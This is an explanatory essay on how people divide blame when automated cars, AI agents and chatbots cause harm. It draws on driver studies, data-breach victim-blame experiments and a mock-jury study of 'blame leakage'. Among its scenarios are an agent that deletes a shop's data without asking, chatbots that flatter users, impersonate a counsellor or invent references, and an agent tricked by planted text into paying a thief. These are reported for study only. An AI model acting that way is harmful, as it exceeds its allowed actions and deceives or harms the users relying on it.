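### Drivers who could hardly have prevented the crash

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone more directly than Awad and colleagues did. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself well for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and alerted its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, Robyn had been watching the road, choosing a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

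Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but this did not make them more lenient. They held Robyn, the driver, far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer, and distraction did not shift responsibility towards either. They blamed Robyn about as much for an unintentional lapse of attention as for deliberately doing something else.

It is reasonable to blame a driver for reading the news at the wheel, even if nothing could have prevented the outcome a few minutes later. Blame is harder to justify when a driver's mind drifts, because this happens to nearly everyone who watches a machine for long enough. Participants mostly argued that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and knew that it needed watching. The few who mentioned the limits of human attention held Robyn less responsible. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about the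 research on those limits, so participants may have judged Robyn harshly partly because they didn't know about it.

People can blame the supervisor heavily and still blame the company. *Plenty of blame to go around* (Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier, 2021) used a story based on the Uber crash in Tempe. A professional test driver called Kate looks at her phone, and her car kills a pedestrian who is crossing illegally. In two studies, with 310 and 260 people, the company said the car needed constant human oversight, said it didn't, or said nothing about it. In a fourth version, Kate had switched off the self-driving mode.

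Participants held Kate most responsible in every version, although Copp and colleagues had expected them to hold the company more responsible when it had said that nobody needed to watch the car. Participants also held the company partly responsible, even when it had required Kate to pay attention at all times. Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023) report the same pattern in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, where participants held the test driver more responsible than the manufacturer but assigned some responsibility to both. A company therefore seems to be only partly protected from blame when it tells the human to supervise, and being told that supervision is unnecessary seems to protect the human less than one would expect.

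In a more recent study, *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 780 people read about a hospital AI system that gave a patient too low a priority, after which the patient died. In some versions a nurse had to approve the system's decisions, in others the nurse could only step in to stop them, and in others the nurse had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the nurse's responsibility much the same in the first two versions, although lawyers and regulators treat approving decisions and being able to stop them as importantly different. Ratings of the nurse changed sharply when the nurse had no control, presumably because participants excused the nurse for what the nurse couldn't stop. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

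A second experiment in the same work varied whether the system responded to the considerations people thought important, and whether someone involved understood what it could and couldn't do. When these conditions were not met, participants held the hospital's board and IT staff more responsible, but, as with Kate, they did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

### Passengers who had no control

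Control over the car doesn't fully explain whom people blame for a crash. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants. The experiments compared three people who weren't driving when a car injured a pedestrian: the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants held the owner and the driverless taxi's passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi's passenger. They did so in both China and South Korea, and whether or not the person was in the car at the time.

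Participants thought that people using driverless cars should have foreseen what using such a car might lead to, though not that they had more control. Zhai and colleagues offer this expectation of foresight as the explanation. The lack of a driver may also contribute. An ordinary taxi has a human driver who can take the blame, but in a driverless taxi the passenger may be the only human in the car to hold responsible.

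Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, found that people put little blame on users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government. Other results show people holding a passenger in a driverless car more responsible than a taxi passenger. Both results can be true if people give the taxi passenger almost no blame and the passenger in the driverless car slightly more.

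How much control the human has still matters a great deal. In *Human and machine drivers* (2023), another experiment by Zhai, Wang and Liu, people held the human less responsible the more automated the car was, partly because they thought the human had less control. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick report that people shifted blame from the human to others when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm. But being able to override the car may be enough to bring the blame back to the human. In an earlier experiment by McManus and Rutchick, which Copp and colleagues describe, people blamed an owner who could have overridden a self-driving car about as much as the driver of an ordinary one.

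People may also accept responsibility as part of their job. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station to imagine a crash involving a self-driving ambulance whose crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on an ordinary trip, 21 named the crew as most responsible and eight named the driving system or its manufacturer. For an emergency trip, the numbers were 19 and nine. One participant would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for what the system did. A survey of one station can't show what the public thinks, but it suggests that people don't always judge their own role leniently.

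### From the road to the invoice

In the invoice case, approving the wrong account number on a confirmation screen would resemble a missed intervention, because the agent chose the account and the user failed to stop it. People would probably blame the user at least as much as the agent, though the representative sample suggests the difference would be small. They might also blame the agent less than if it had paid without asking.

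A missed intervention involves two mistakes, however, and it is less clear that a user who approves a payment to a stranger's account has made one. The secondary driver in Awad and colleagues' car can see the pedestrian, whereas a stranger's account number looks like any other. If the screen warned that the number didn't match the supplier's earlier invoices, clicking "yes" would look like an obvious mistake. If it showed only the digits, people might decide that the agent alone had made a mistake, and blame it accordingly.

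People might still blame the user if the deployer replaced the approval screen with a message saying that the payment would go out in ten minutes unless the user cancelled it. People held the nurse who could only step in about as responsible as the nurse who had to approve each decision. Robyn's case suggests that people may also make little allowance for a user who was busy when the message arrived.

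If the agent never showed the payment to the user, the user had no chance to intervene, much like a passenger in a driverless car. People would then probably put little blame on the user and more on the companies. They might still blame the user more than someone whose human bookkeeper had fallen for the same fake bank details, since people expect those who use driverless cars to foresee trouble. Nobody has tested that comparison with payments.

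In a bad intervention, the user would type the correct account number, and the agent would replace it after reading the attacker's page. Only the agent would have made a mistake, so most of the blame that did not go to the attacker should go to the agent and its makers.

None of these crashes involves an attacker, so the experiments can only indicate how people might divide the blame they don't assign to the attacker. The person harmed in the crashes is also usually a pedestrian, whom the driver had a duty not to hit, whereas a user who fails to stop a payment loses their own money. Stojilović and colleagues did ask about blame for the victim, who was driving another car. Participants blamed the victim slightly more when the car that hit the victim was self-driving (26.3 against 20.9), but the victim had neither chosen the self-driving car nor agreed to watch it.

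## When the person who could have prevented the attack is also its victim

The user in the invoice case loses their own money, whereas a driver who fails to watch an automated car usually hurts somebody else. The closest evidence on careless victims comes from data breach experiments, whose scenarios include an attacker, a company and a user who could have been better protected, but no AI agent.

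### Bob and the stolen password

Ul Haque, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Blame Attribution after a Security Breach based on Compliance Behavior*, told 255 Americans a story about Bob, who processes claims for a health insurer. Bob gets a message recommending two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. He decides not to turn it on. Eight days later, attackers break into an email server and steal several thousand people's login details, including his. The next day they log in to his account and change the password, locking him out. In half the stories the account and the server belong to his employer, and in the other half the account is personal and the server belongs to his email provider.

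Participants then rated statements about whom Bob should blame. The table shows how many agreed somewhat or strongly, grouped by whether they used two-factor authentication for their own email.

| Bob should blame | Users of the protection (128) | Non-users (127) |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, for the compromise | 78.1% | 74.8% |
| Himself, for not turning on the protection | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Himself, for not learning more about it | 84.4% | 72.4% |
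| Himself, for not being more careful about the data in his email | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| His employer, for security vulnerabilities | 31.3% | 37.0% |
| His email provider, for security vulnerabilities | 21.1% | 32.3% |
| His employer, for not explaining the risks | 28.1% | 32.3% |
| His email provider, for not explaining the risks | 14.8% | 22.8% |

Slightly more people thought Bob should blame himself for leaving the protection off than thought he should blame the attacker. The average ratings were close too, at 5.2 and 5.1 for Bob in the two groups and 4.9 and 5.0 for the attacker. (The scale is unclear, because the paper describes seven points but the questionnaire lists five levels of agreement plus "Not Applicable".)

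I doubt that participants considered Bob as guilty as the thieves. Each statement about Bob named a particular failing, while the one about the attacker did not. Some people may also have read "should blame" as advice to Bob, who can change his own settings but gains little from being angry at strangers he will never find.

The figures for the employer and the provider are probably too low, because each was at fault in only half the stories but the percentages include everyone. The true figures could be up to twice as high, but both would still be lower than Bob's.

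Hindsight can't fully explain the criticism of Bob. Before participants learned about the attack, 70% told Ul Haque and colleagues that he had not done the right thing by leaving the protection off. Only about half later thought the protection would have prevented the attack, so at least a quarter of all participants blamed Bob for leaving it off without saying it would have helped. This seems to conflict with the Path Model, in which people blame someone for an unintended harm only if that person could have prevented it. But the question about prevention was ambiguous, because Bob could not have stopped the break-in at the server but could probably have kept the attackers out of his mailbox.

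### Whom Bob would blame

An earlier experiment with a similar story seems to give the opposite result. In *Who Would Bob Blame?*, Peck, Coman and colleagues (2020) recruited 237 people who did not use two-factor authentication. In this version, the attackers break into Google's server, which Google doesn't notice immediately, and Google fails to warn its users. Participants wrote in their own words whom Bob would blame, and could name more than one party. 62% named Google, 40% named Bob himself and about 30% named the hackers.

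The choice of participants can't explain the reversal, because the non-users in the later experiment also blamed Bob more than the company. Google's failure to warn anyone probably explains part of it. The question participants were asked also matters, because people can think Bob should blame himself and still expect him to blame Google. Several participants wrote that he would blame others, and one suggested he would be too ashamed to admit his mistake. If they are right about victims, angry complaints from defrauded customers would make the wider public seem to blame an agent's deployer more than it does.

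Peck and colleagues conclude that people hold users more accountable when their carelessness exposes other people's data. Participants agreed more strongly that Bob should have turned on the protection when the account belonged to his employer, and some mentioned the clients whose insurance claims he handled. But about as many expected him to blame himself when he used the account for work (41%) as when he used it only for private purposes (38%). The difference was larger for Google, which about half the participants named when the account was his employer's and about 70% named when it was his own.

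The experiment also varied whether the message Bob ignored described the risks and showed a masked figure. Across all the stories, 47% of those who saw this more frightening version expected Bob to blame himself, compared with 33% of the others. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 30. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference went the other way when Bob used a personal account only for private purposes. Peck and colleagues also consider the wording less important than the type of account and its use. Still, it makes sense that ignoring a sterner warning would look worse.

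Most participants expected Bob to blame Google, but 81% thought Google was right not to force the protection on him. Their usual reason was that the choice should be his. People seem to want companies to leave such decisions to users, but to expect users to blame the company when a decision turns out badly.

### Leniency towards people like oneself

In the later experiment, people who used the protection were harder on Bob, while non-users were harder on the organizations. Ul Haque and colleagues explain this as defensive attribution, an idea from the psychologist Kelly Shaver. According to Shaver, people blame someone less if they resemble that person, because they could end up in the same position and would not want to be blamed themselves. The non-users had made the same choice as Bob, so they had a reason to excuse him.

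The evidence for this explanation is weak. The two groups hardly differed on the most direct statement, that Bob should blame himself for not turning on the protection. Participants had also decided for themselves whether to use two-factor authentication, so the groups differed in other ways. The non-users were about five years older on average, and fewer of them thought such an attack was possible (81% against 92%). Someone who thinks an attack is unlikely has little reason to use the protection or to blame Bob for not using it. This would produce the same pattern even if participants had no wish to protect themselves from blame.

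Studies of accidents have found mixed support for Shaver's idea. Jerry Burger's 1981 meta-analysis of 22 studies supported it, especially when participants had a strong personal connection to the case. But in *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, Moroi asked 153 students to judge the perpetrators and victims of four traffic accidents and found no support for the prediction about personal relevance.

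If similarity does matter, people who let agents pay their own bills should judge the user in the invoice case less harshly than people who still pay by hand. The user's harshest critics might then be people who refused the technology, unlike in Bob's case, where the harshest critics had adopted a technology that he refused.

### The wish for a just world

Another explanation comes from Melvin Lerner's just-world theory, according to which people want to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens this belief. People may respond by helping the victim, but if they can't help, or helping would require too much sacrifice, they may decide that the victim is a bad person or behaved badly.

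In an experiment by Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, participants watched a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Nearly all voted to stop the shocks when they had the chance. Those who could not stop them and expected them to continue thought less of her character. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* explains that the theory predicts even more blame for victims whose own behaviour makes the suffering seem deserved. Bob would be such a victim, and a user who trusted software with a bank account might be one too.

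Nataraj-Hansen and Richards (2022), in *Why do fraud victims get blamed?*, apply the theory to online fraud, whose victims often hear from family, friends and professionals that they were stupid or gullible. These victims very rarely get their money back, so nobody can feel that justice was done. They propose this as an explanation for the blame but did not test it in an experiment. If they are right, people would blame the user in the invoice case less if the bank or the deployer refunded the $2,000, even though the user did the same thing.

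The evidence for just-world theory is mixed. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, combined 55 results from experiments on whether people think less of innocent victims. The effect was larger when the suffering was real and vivid. Those studies also tended to be older, but two new experiments confirmed that people judge victims more harshly when the emotional impact is greater. People may therefore judge the victim less harshly in a short written story about a misdirected payment than in a real case where a friend loses their savings. *Blaming the Victim of Acquaintance Rape*, a review of a much-studied area, finds little evidence that people with stronger just-world beliefs blame those victims more.

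People may also hide their blame, since blaming victims openly seems unkind. In *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (2019), Hafer, Rubel and Drolet report that participants rarely said a victim was to blame. But when the victim's suffering posed a stronger threat to the belief in a just world, they attributed more of it to things the victim could have controlled. Someone might likewise tell the user "it's not your fault" and then ask why nobody checked the account number. A questionnaire only about blame would miss the second remark. Most of the statements about Bob named something he could have done differently, which may be one reason so many people agreed with them.

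### When nobody knows who the attacker is

Both of Bob's stories make it clear that criminals stole the passwords, but the user of a tricked agent may never learn who the attacker was, or even that there was one. If people blame victims more when they have no offender to think about, they would blame the user more than Bob.

Twardawski, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Role of just-world beliefs, victim identifiability, and the salience of an alternative*, tested whether the link between just-world beliefs and victim blaming depends on whether the story prominently features someone else, such as an offender. They also varied whether participants received identifying information about the victim. In their first study, with 363 people, this information strengthened the link when there was no prominent offender and weakened it when there was one. Identifying the victim seemed to encourage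 people with strong just-world beliefs to blame the victim, unless they also had an offender to consider.

This pattern did not appear in a second study, which had an improved design and 1,143 participants, three times as many as the first. Just-world beliefs and the prominence of a second person were each related to victim blame, but neither changed the effect of the other. I would give the second study more weight because it was larger. Its results suggest that drawing attention to an attacker affects how people in general judge the victim, not only how strong believers in a just world do.

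Niemi and Young (2016) found that participants blamed the victim less when a story was worded to focus on the perpetrator instead of the victim. The invoice case can be worded either way. "A thief tricked the agent into sending $2,000" puts the thief first, while "a customer lost $2,000 after letting an AI agent pay a bill" doesn't mention the thief at all. Readers might sympathize more with the user after reading the first sentence, even if nobody ever catches the thief.

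An attacker can be prominent without being identified, and these experiments did not separate the two. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, by Blanke and Twardawski, describes a planned study of whether identifying the offender matters. For the user, identifying the attacker could matter less than establishing that there was an attack. The user can still blame an unknown thief, but if nobody finds the planted text, the user knows only that the agent paid the wrong account.

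In the five studies of *Someone to blame*, learning about a single identified person in need could make people less willing to help if they could hold that person responsible for the trouble. This was especially true of people who strongly believed that the world is just. A news story that names the user and describes their carelessness might therefore win them less support than one about an anonymous customer.

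### When the language model does the manipulating

None of these victims had used an AI system. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about language models that manipulate their users, for example by flattering them or steering them towards certain products. In each of eleven scenarios, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one. If they noticed manipulation, the interviewer asked who was responsible.

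Whom participants held responsible depended on the kind of manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When it gave academic references that it had probably made up, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. Six participants held the user responsible when the chatbot offered exaggerated praise, and one of them complained that users trust such systems blindly. Some participants divided the responsibility or didn't know whom to blame.

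Shi and colleagues think people tend to hold the company responsible when a manipulative reply looks like a deliberate design choice, and are more likely to hold the model or the user responsible when it looks like normal chatbot behaviour. A payment to a thief's account doesn't benefit the deployer, so people may see it as the model's error, as many did with the false references. Disclaimers also affected some participants' judgements. One said that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area", but still held both the company and the model responsible.

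Participants who blamed the user were usually thinking of someone who could read the suspicious reply. In the invoice case, the user never saw the planted text and may have had no way of noticing anything wrong. One participant said of politically slanted answers that users can't avoid manipulation they don't realize is happening. The sample was also small and made up of people in their late teens and twenties, many of them studying technical subjects. The manipulation they discussed came from the company's own product, not from an outsider who had turned it against its user.

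### Refusing protection and delegating a task

Bob received a specific security recommendation, could easily have followed it, and chose not to. The user in the simplest version of the invoice case only asked an agent to pay a bill. Nobody offered the user a safeguard against this attack, and a general warning that agents make mistakes is much less specific than the message Bob received. The user should therefore get less blame than Bob did.

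A closer match for Bob would be a user who switched off payment confirmations after the deployer had recommended keeping them on. Researchers could compare that user with one whose agent never offered confirmations, keeping the theft the same in both stories. If participants blamed both users equally, the blame would be for relying on an agent at all. If they blamed only the first, it would be for refusing protection, and researchers could infer little from Bob's ratings about people who merely delegate a task.

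People may also blame the user more in the invoice case because nobody broke into the deployer's systems. Those who don't know how prompt injection works may see no mistake except the user's decision to trust the agent. In both of Bob's stories, by contrast, attackers broke into an organization's server, which is easy to recognize as a failure of that organization's security.

The user would not be the only victim if the $2,000 belonged to their employer, or if the attacker had used the agent to copy clients' records. Peck and colleagues' participants expected Bob to take more care with his employer's account than with his own, so people would probably judge an employee who handed such a task to an agent more strictly than someone who lost only their own money.

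## Where the AI's share of blame goes when only people and companies can be at fault

Participants in an experiment can assign blame to an AI, but a jury can't, because an AI system is not a legal person. If a juror thinks the agent in the invoice case deserves a fifth of the blame, that fifth has to increase what somebody else owes or reduce what the victim gets back. Real verdict forms never list the AI, so court records can't show how much blame jurors would have given it, or who ended up with that blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault in a case twice, first with the AI on the list and then without it. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share moves to the victim or the AI's user instead of the company that deployed it.

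### Four lawsuits

Each juror judged two of four invented cases. In all of them, the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the AI's user and the company that developed and deployed the AI.

In the kidnapping case, a fan of a TikTok influencer makes fake recordings of her crying that she has been kidnapped. He makes one with an AI tool and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software, then shares them on a fan forum. A scammer plays one to her husband, who sends $100,000 without calling her to check. The police never find the scammer or learn which recording he used.

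In the weight-loss case, a man asks an AI for a diet for his obese friend and passes it on, along with the AI's warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor first. He adds his own suggestion of a weekly 24-hour fast. The friend knows he has a kidney condition but ignores the warning, and ends up in hospital. The diet was safe, but the fasting harmed his kidneys.

In the manuscript case, a novelist emails his unpublished book to a few friends as an ordinary PDF, although his publisher had suggested links that don't allow downloads. One friend, an editor, uploads the file to an AI system and asks it to write his feedback. The company behind the AI trains it on uploads unless users opt out. Strangers later get the AI to reproduce long excerpts, which they post online, and the publisher cancels a $100,000 deal.

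In the data-loss case, the owners of an electronics shop and a restaurant share a web server. The shop owner manages it and has ignored two emails recommending free backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server full, assumes order data more than a week old is useless, and without asking deletes this data, most of which belongs to the shop.

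None of these four cases involves an outsider hijacking the user's own agent. In the kidnapping case, a criminal tricks a human, and jurors had no way to assign him any fault. In the data-loss case, an agent does damage while working for its user, but there is no attacker. The victim in all four cases is someone other than the user, unlike in the invoice case.

### From facts to fault

Jurors first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. Conduct counted as fault only if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened without that conduct, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. A surgeon who infects a patient by operating with unwashed hands meets all three conditions.

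Jurors then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it. Each question came with a one-line statement that gave the answer, for example, that the deployer could easily have made the AI ask before deleting files.

The questions follow the steps of Malle and colleagues' Path Model, so Nguyen and colleagues could test how well the model predicts fault. Among parties that caused the harm unintentionally, they ranked those with both an obligation and the capacity to prevent it highest, followed by those with only one, then those with neither. When jurors divided the fault among the parties other than the AI, the higher-ranked party got at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one in 84.0% of 381 comparisons. Randomly shuffling each juror's percentages among those parties would have produced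 57.6%.

The model was much worse at predicting equal shares. Parties with identical answers to every question received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37.3% of 287 comparisons, compared with 26.9% under random shuffling. A yes-or-no answer leaves out how strong a duty was and how easy the precaution would have been. If the agent in the invoice case had shown a confirmation screen, the user and the deployer might both have been obliged and able to prevent the theft. The model would not predict which of them gets more fault.

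The jurors read the answers just before they divided the fault, so the result shows only that the percentages people assign roughly follow such facts once they accept them. In a real trial, the lawyers would dispute whether the deployer could easily have added a safeguard.

### How often jurors blamed the AI

Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both of their cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of 389 records, where a record is one juror's answers about one case. The table also shows the division of fault that the facts of each case were meant to suggest.

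| Case | Victim | Deployer | User | Records that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | 20% | 0% | 80% | 15.6% |
| Weight loss | 50% | 0% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Manuscript | 10% | 45% | 45% | 39.6% |
| Data loss | 50% | 25% | 25% | 37.1% |

Jurors blamed the AI more often when it had clearly contributed to the harm. Some treated the AI as independent of its maker. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the shop's data and would not separately blame the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it to.

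### Two measures of leakage

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault. They reminded the jurors of their earlier percentages and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user.

Whether blame has leaked depends on where the AI's share should have gone. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should absorb all of it. Leakage is then the part of the AI's share that the deployer does not take on:

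*Absolute leakage = AI's old share − (deployer's new share − deployer's old share)*

The proportional measure assumes that the victim, the deployer and the user should all grow by the same factor until their shares total 100%. Leakage is the amount by which the deployer falls short of its rescaled share:

*Rescaled share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's old share)*

*Proportional leakage = deployer's rescaled share − deployer's new share*

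Three jurors at first divided the blame in the manuscript case identically, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each then reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | −8 points |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | 0 points |
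| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, which is more than the deployer would have received if everyone's proportions had stayed the same. The second kept those proportions. The third reduced the deployer's share by 10 points, although the juror had learned only that the deployer's product could not be at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues counted leakage only if the victim's or the user's share of blame exceeded the expected share by more than one point and by more than a tenth of the AI's previous share. They set these thresholds to avoid counting rounding errors.

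| Who received the leaked blame | Absolute measure (97 records) | Proportional measure (95 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The proportional measure leaves out two records in which the AI had all the fault, because the other parties had no shares of fault to keep in proportion. Both percentages cover only the records in which the AI had some fault. Among all 389 records, blame leaked in about 18% on the absolute measure and 7% on the proportional one.

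### Which measure is fairer?

The absolute measure is fair only if a company should be responsible for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to this view, but they support it by comparing the AI to a product and to an employee. A product's maker may have to pay for defects even if it was careful, and an employer takes on its employee's share of fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two figures, which put the employer at 64%, above the 60% at which the state can make one defendant pay every defendant's share.

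The proportional measure resembles how American law usually handles a wrongdoer who can't pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a California court divided an insolvent party's share between two others in proportion to their fault, which raised their shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. The comparison is imperfect because the AI is the deployer's own product, while an insolvent wrongdoer may have no connection to the other defendants.

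The absolute measure probably overstates the problem. About 25 of the 97 records come from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, where the facts included no evidence that the deployer had contributed to the harm. The measure still counts jurors as leaking blame if they declined to give the AI's share to a company that seemed innocent. Jurors had also learned that fault means careless conduct, and nobody's conduct changed when the AI was taken off the list. Because the percentages still had to total 100, a consistent juror might have raised everyone's share in proportion, as the second juror did.

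But the proportional measure can miss the most worrying cases. Suppose a juror gives the AI 65% of the blame, the deployer nothing, and the victim and the user 35% between them. Rescaling without the AI raises the victim and the user's combined share to 100%, and the measure shows no leakage. But the juror blamed the AI in place of the deployer, so the deployer gets no blame once the AI can't be at fault.

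Both measures can also count a change of mind as leakage. Every juror had to divide the fault again without the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much the answers would have shifted anyway. Real jurors would also never see the AI listed and then removed. Some might hold the company responsible from the start, reasoning like the mock juror who moved the AI's share to its maker because, if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". An experiment could leave the AI off the list from the beginning for half the jurors and check whether the victim's share differs.

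### How percentages become money

A juror's percentages affect how much the victim receives, but the effect varies by state, partly because states treat the victim's own fault differently. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's share, so a victim who loses $100,000 and is 10% at fault can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Many states compromise by deducting the victim's share up to a limit and awarding nothing if the share exceeds it.

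Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026) lists four states with contributory negligence (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia), plus the District of Columbia. Ten states generally apply comparative negligence with no limit on the victim's share of fault. In another ten, a victim who is 50% or more at fault recovers nothing, and in 25 the threshold is 51%. South Dakota compares the two sides' fault only if the victim's negligence was slight.

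Another set of rules decides what happens when one defendant can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim goes without any share that a defendant can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any defendant who is partly at fault. That defendant can then demand the others' shares from them (called contribution), but may recover little if they are bankrupt or missing. Under a modified version of this rule, a defendant owes the full damages only if its own share of the fault is large enough, often more than half.

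Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026) lists seven states with full joint and several liability, 29 with a modified version and 14 with several liability.

The next table shows how these rules apply to the three jurors in the manuscript case, assuming the editor who uploaded the novel has no money, the court deducts the victim's share, and the modified rule applies from 51%.

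| Juror's division (victim / deployer / user) | Several liability | Modified joint and several | Joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Near a threshold, a small difference in assigned fault can greatly change the damages. The second juror gave the deployer only eight points less fault than the first, but under the modified rule this costs the novelist $43,000. Under contributory negligence, the novelist would recover nothing under any of these jurors' allocations.

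### Whether jurors adjust the facts to suit the result

A juror who feels sorry for the victim might change a percentage to get past such a threshold. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors a rule with a threshold and taught others only the rules without one. The jurors then divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed what each party would owe or receive.

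Few answers crossed a threshold. Among jurors who knew of one, the answer crossed it in 10 of 258 records, nine times in the victim's favour. Among jurors who did not, the answer crossed one in 3 of 131 records. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself. Together, they increased the proportion of answers on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points, an effect that chance would produce about one time in 28.

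The total is low partly because of where jurors started. Only 137 of the 258 records had an earlier answer that was on the victim's losing side and within the range that Nguyen and colleagues had chosen in advance as close enough to test the rule. Eight of those crossed to the winning side. For the rule that pays nothing to a victim who is 50% or more at fault, three of 27 did. That is still a minority, but the numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect.

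Jurors who crossed a threshold never mentioned the rule or the money when they explained their new percentages. One raised the deployer's share in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly the 51% needed, assuming that the company had told the editor his data would be safe, though the case didn't include this detail. Another lowered the novelist's share from 20% to zero after deciding that he could not have foreseen what the editor would do. A third lowered the shop owner's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. One juror had explained every earlier answer but left the explanation blank after crossing the threshold.

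This looks like what Alicke calls blame validation, in which people look for facts that support a verdict they already favour. But some jurors may have sincerely reconsidered the case. Others may have hidden their motive because Nguyen and colleagues paid a bonus for the most persuasive explanations, and admitting to changing the facts for the money would not have been persuasive.

Real juries seem to adjust their findings more often. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 jury findings from American states with and without a rule under which victims who are more than 50% at fault get nothing.

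| Victim's share of the fault | States without the limit | States with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Victims who were mostly at fault have little reason to sue in a state with the limit, which could explain why so few findings there exceed 50%. It only partly explains the extra findings just below the limit. If the missing cases had never gone to trial, findings of 40–49% should have risen from 12.1% to about 14% of the total, but they rose to 19.5%. Best and Donohue conclude that juries were lowering victims' shares of the blame so that they could still receive compensation. Nearly all of these juries probably knew about the limit, because most of the states require or allow judges to explain it.

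The evidence from real juries is not experimental, so other differences between the states could have contributed. But the mock jurors had reasons not to change their answers. They had already chosen percentages, which the survey showed them again, and no real victim would be left without compensation. A real jury sees the victim in court, discusses the case as a group, and can consider the limit before choosing percentages. An earlier mock-jury experiment that Best and Donohue describe found weak evidence that jurors who know the effect of their percentages assign less fault to the victim. Those jurors also awarded smaller damages, which cancelled out most of the benefit to the victim.

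The mock jurors were also an unusual group. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey dropped out, many perhaps because of the arithmetic and comprehension questions at the start. Awad and colleagues' result about drivers and machines shrank considerably in a sample that matched the American public, so the leakage figures might also change in such a sample.

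### Would joint and several liability help?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability whenever two or more parties cause a single harm by carelessly deploying or using generative AI. The victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had shifted much of the AI's share of blame to a user with no money. They cite similar exceptions for pollution in Nevada and Oregon and a European directive on defective products. They also expect that jurors would rarely assign fault to an innocent company just to get the victim paid, since few mock jurors crossed a threshold. The findings from real juries cast some doubt on this expectation, although they concern the victim's share of blame rather than a company's.

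The proposal works only for blame that leaks to the user. Nguyen and colleagues concede that it does nothing when blame leaks to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 records on the absolute measure. In the 17 records where blame leaked to both, the proposal would solve only part of the problem. The third juror's division leaves the novelist $25,000 worse off under several liability than if the deployer absorbed the AI's whole share, and still $15,000 worse off under joint and several liability.

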